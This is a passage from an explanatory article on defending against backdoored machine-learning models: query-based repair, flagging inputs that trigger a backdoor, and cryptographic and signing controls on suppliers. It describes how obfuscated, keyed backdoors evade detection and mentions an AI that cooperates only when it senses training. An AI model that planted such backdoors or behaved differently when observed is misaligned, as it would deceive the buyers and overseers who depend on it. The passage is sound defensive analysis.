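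The planter can still decide exactly where the answer falls within that tolerance. A second version of the method prevents this if the true labels contain only harmless random noise. The buyer compares the model's answers with some labelled examples, estimates the bias the planter introduced, and subtracts it. The planter can then make an applicant's prediction noisier but can't push its average up or down. The error also grows by a factor of order n^0.9 instead of n.

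The method extends to polynomials of degree k by using k + 1 points on each line, but errors can then grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k, where n is the number of features. For 100 features and degree 2, this factor is around 160,000.

Yes-or-no tasks need a different technique. If each of the n inputs is +1 or −1, any function of them can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₃x₇. The technique assumes that the true labels are close to a function whose weights are each either 0 or at least τ in size, and that the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)². Each weight in the model's own sum then differs from the corresponding weight in that function by at most τ/3.

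A product whose true weight is at least τ therefore has a weight of at least 2τ/3 in the model, and a product whose true weight is 0 has a weight of at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find all the products with weights above this gap by querying the model. The list is the same for every sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor. The buyer then discards the model and estimates the weights of the listed products from labelled data.

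The method covers shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs. It runs in polynomial time for rules whose products involve at most log₂ n inputs. The algorithm the paper cites for learning such rules from random examples alone takes about n^(log n) steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for that task.

The accuracy requirement is again very strict. For yes-or-no labels, the model's error rate can be at most (τ/12)². Since τ can't exceed 1, the theorem never covers a model that is wrong more than about 0.7% of the time, such as a loan classifier with 95% accuracy. For 100 inputs and rules of that logarithmic size, the limit is one error in 360,000.

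The buyer can test whether the supplier's model is accurate enough, but often can't verify the assumption about the true labels. All these results also assume that inputs are uniformly distributed, which loan applications are not. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that some assumption about the distribution is unavoidable. An earlier result of Feldman shows that, over arbitrary distributions, querying a model gives essentially no advantage over random labelled examples, so the buyer might as well train a new model. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary, and none of their theorems covers an ordinary image classifier or a language model. But their methods only query the model, so obfuscating it doesn't help whoever planted the backdoor.

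### Flagging activated inputs as they arrive

A defender can also leave the model unchanged and examine each input before acting on the model's answer. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender who has the model's complete description can recognise an input that activates the backdoor. In their game, the attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest model f from some class of models. A trigger x\* is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker sees x\* and picks a backdoored model f\* that disagrees with f on x\* but on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with x\*, and has to say which.

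A defence is possible because x\* is drawn at random. Suppose every model in the class answers "yes" on exactly one input. If the attacker knew x\* before choosing f, they could let f answer "yes" only on x\*, and f\* only on some other random input. Whether the defender received f with a random input or f\* with x\*, they would see a model and an input on which it answers "no", and couldn't tell the two cases apart.

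With a random trigger and no limit on computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. The defence therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

To test a suspicious input, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, where ε is the probability that a random input is altered, labels them with the delivered model and trains a new model on them. A sample this small contains no altered input at least 80% of the time. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the suspicious input if the new models' majority prediction for it differs from the delivered model's. The probability of a mistake is at most about 15 · VC · ε, which is 1.5% for a VC dimension of 1,000 and an ε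 of one in a million.

A keyed backdoor with a 128-bit key easily satisfies the condition on ε, since it changes the model's output on about one input in 2¹²⁸. The general learning method behind the formula takes exponential time, but if the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defence is efficient too. The defence doesn't use the delivered model's internals, so the planter couldn't defeat it by obfuscating a model whose behaviour is easy to learn.

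Christiano and colleagues prove that flagging can fail completely when a model is impossible to learn efficiently. Their attacker delivers an obfuscated program whose answers look random but are computed from a secret key. The backdoored version contains a modified key that works everywhere except at x\*, plus a stored wrong answer for x\*. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than random guessing.

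Decision trees have a defence that is much faster than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after k questions receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. Suppose x\* reaches a leaf after a questions in f and b questions in f\*. Every input that gives the same answers to those questions reaches the same two leaves, and at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs do so. The trees disagree on all of these inputs, so 2^−(a+b) can't exceed ε.

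A backdoor that alters very few inputs therefore needs a deep leaf in at least one of the two trees. In an honest tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a thousand goes deeper than 20 questions. If ε is below 2⁻⁴¹, x\* will almost certainly go deeper than 20 questions in the backdoored tree, so the defender can flag any input that goes that deep. This check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once.

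Christiano and colleagues call a defence like this mechanistic because it uses the way the model computes its answer. A similar approach is to monitor a network for unusual internal activity, but a counterexample by Thomas Read shows that this can fail. Read built a formula that agrees with the simple rule "the last two inputs are both 1" on every input except one. On random inputs, every step of the formula receives each possible combination of values at least one-eighth of the time, so the one input that breaks the rule produces nothing unusual at any single step.

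The guarantee also assumes a random trigger, so it doesn't apply to the bank, where Snoogle decides which applications activate the backdoor. The learning method might still catch the low-bit backdoor in practice, because a new model trained on ordinary digit images would probably label an activated image of a 3 as "3", while the delivered model would label it "8".

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that the two theories make opposite assumptions. In their own work, the attacker picks the input but not the task, which comes from nature. In the flagging game, the attacker picks the task and the input is random. Neither paper has a result that protects a buyer when the attacker controls both the task and the input.

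Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of being in training. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying for that problem, because a similar learning process would have produced the behaviour. They consider mechanistic defences more promising, but have few examples of them.

### Controls on the supplier

The buyer can also impose conditions before accepting a model. The table lists four such conditions and the attacks each would stop, assuming the buyer specifies the training program and the data.

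| Attack | Proof that the specified training ran | Same proof, with random numbers the supplier can't choose | Developer's signature on the file | Refusing models the buyer can't read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier adds a check or edits the weights | yes | yes | no | no |
| Supplier hides a check by obfuscating the model | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Supplier tampers with the random numbers used in training | no | yes | no | no |
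| Outsider poisons the training data | no | no | no | no |
| Someone alters the file after release | yes | yes | yes | no |

A supplier can use cryptography to prove that it ran a given program on given data, and the buyer can check the proof with much less work than repeating the training. To stop the random-feature backdoor, the buyer also needs assurance that the random numbers were generated properly. Goldwasser and colleagues list three solutions: the buyer can supply the numbers, the supplier can prove that it generated them properly, or several servers can generate them together with a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one server is honest. If the buyer supplies the numbers, it should fix the data and the training program first, so that the supplier can't adapt them to numbers it has seen.

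Any of these defences would also stop Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor, because the person planting it must choose the secret key before drawing the first layer's weights.

Producing the proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. The approach also suits only a buyer who knows exactly what training to request and lacks only the computers to do it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the buyer, like the bank, also relies on the supplier's expertise, and they leave that case open.

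A much easier defence is for the developer to sign the model, including its code and any chat template, and for the buyer to check the signature before using the model. This would expose a volunteer who added a trigger phrase while converting a language model to another format. It wouldn't protect the bank from Snoogle, which could sign a backdoored classifier as easily as a clean one.

Buyers lose nothing for now by refusing models they can't read, but that could change if obfuscation became practical. Kalavasis and colleagues compare obfuscation to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source. Many language-model developers protect their work by only letting customers query the model. With obfuscation, they could let customers run it on their own computers instead.

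If the bank refuses an obfuscated model, the supplier might offer a hosted service instead. This would be worse for the bank, which still couldn't read the model and would also have no fixed copy to test. Refusing obfuscated models protects the bank only if it also refuses hosted ones and insists on a readable file that it runs itself.
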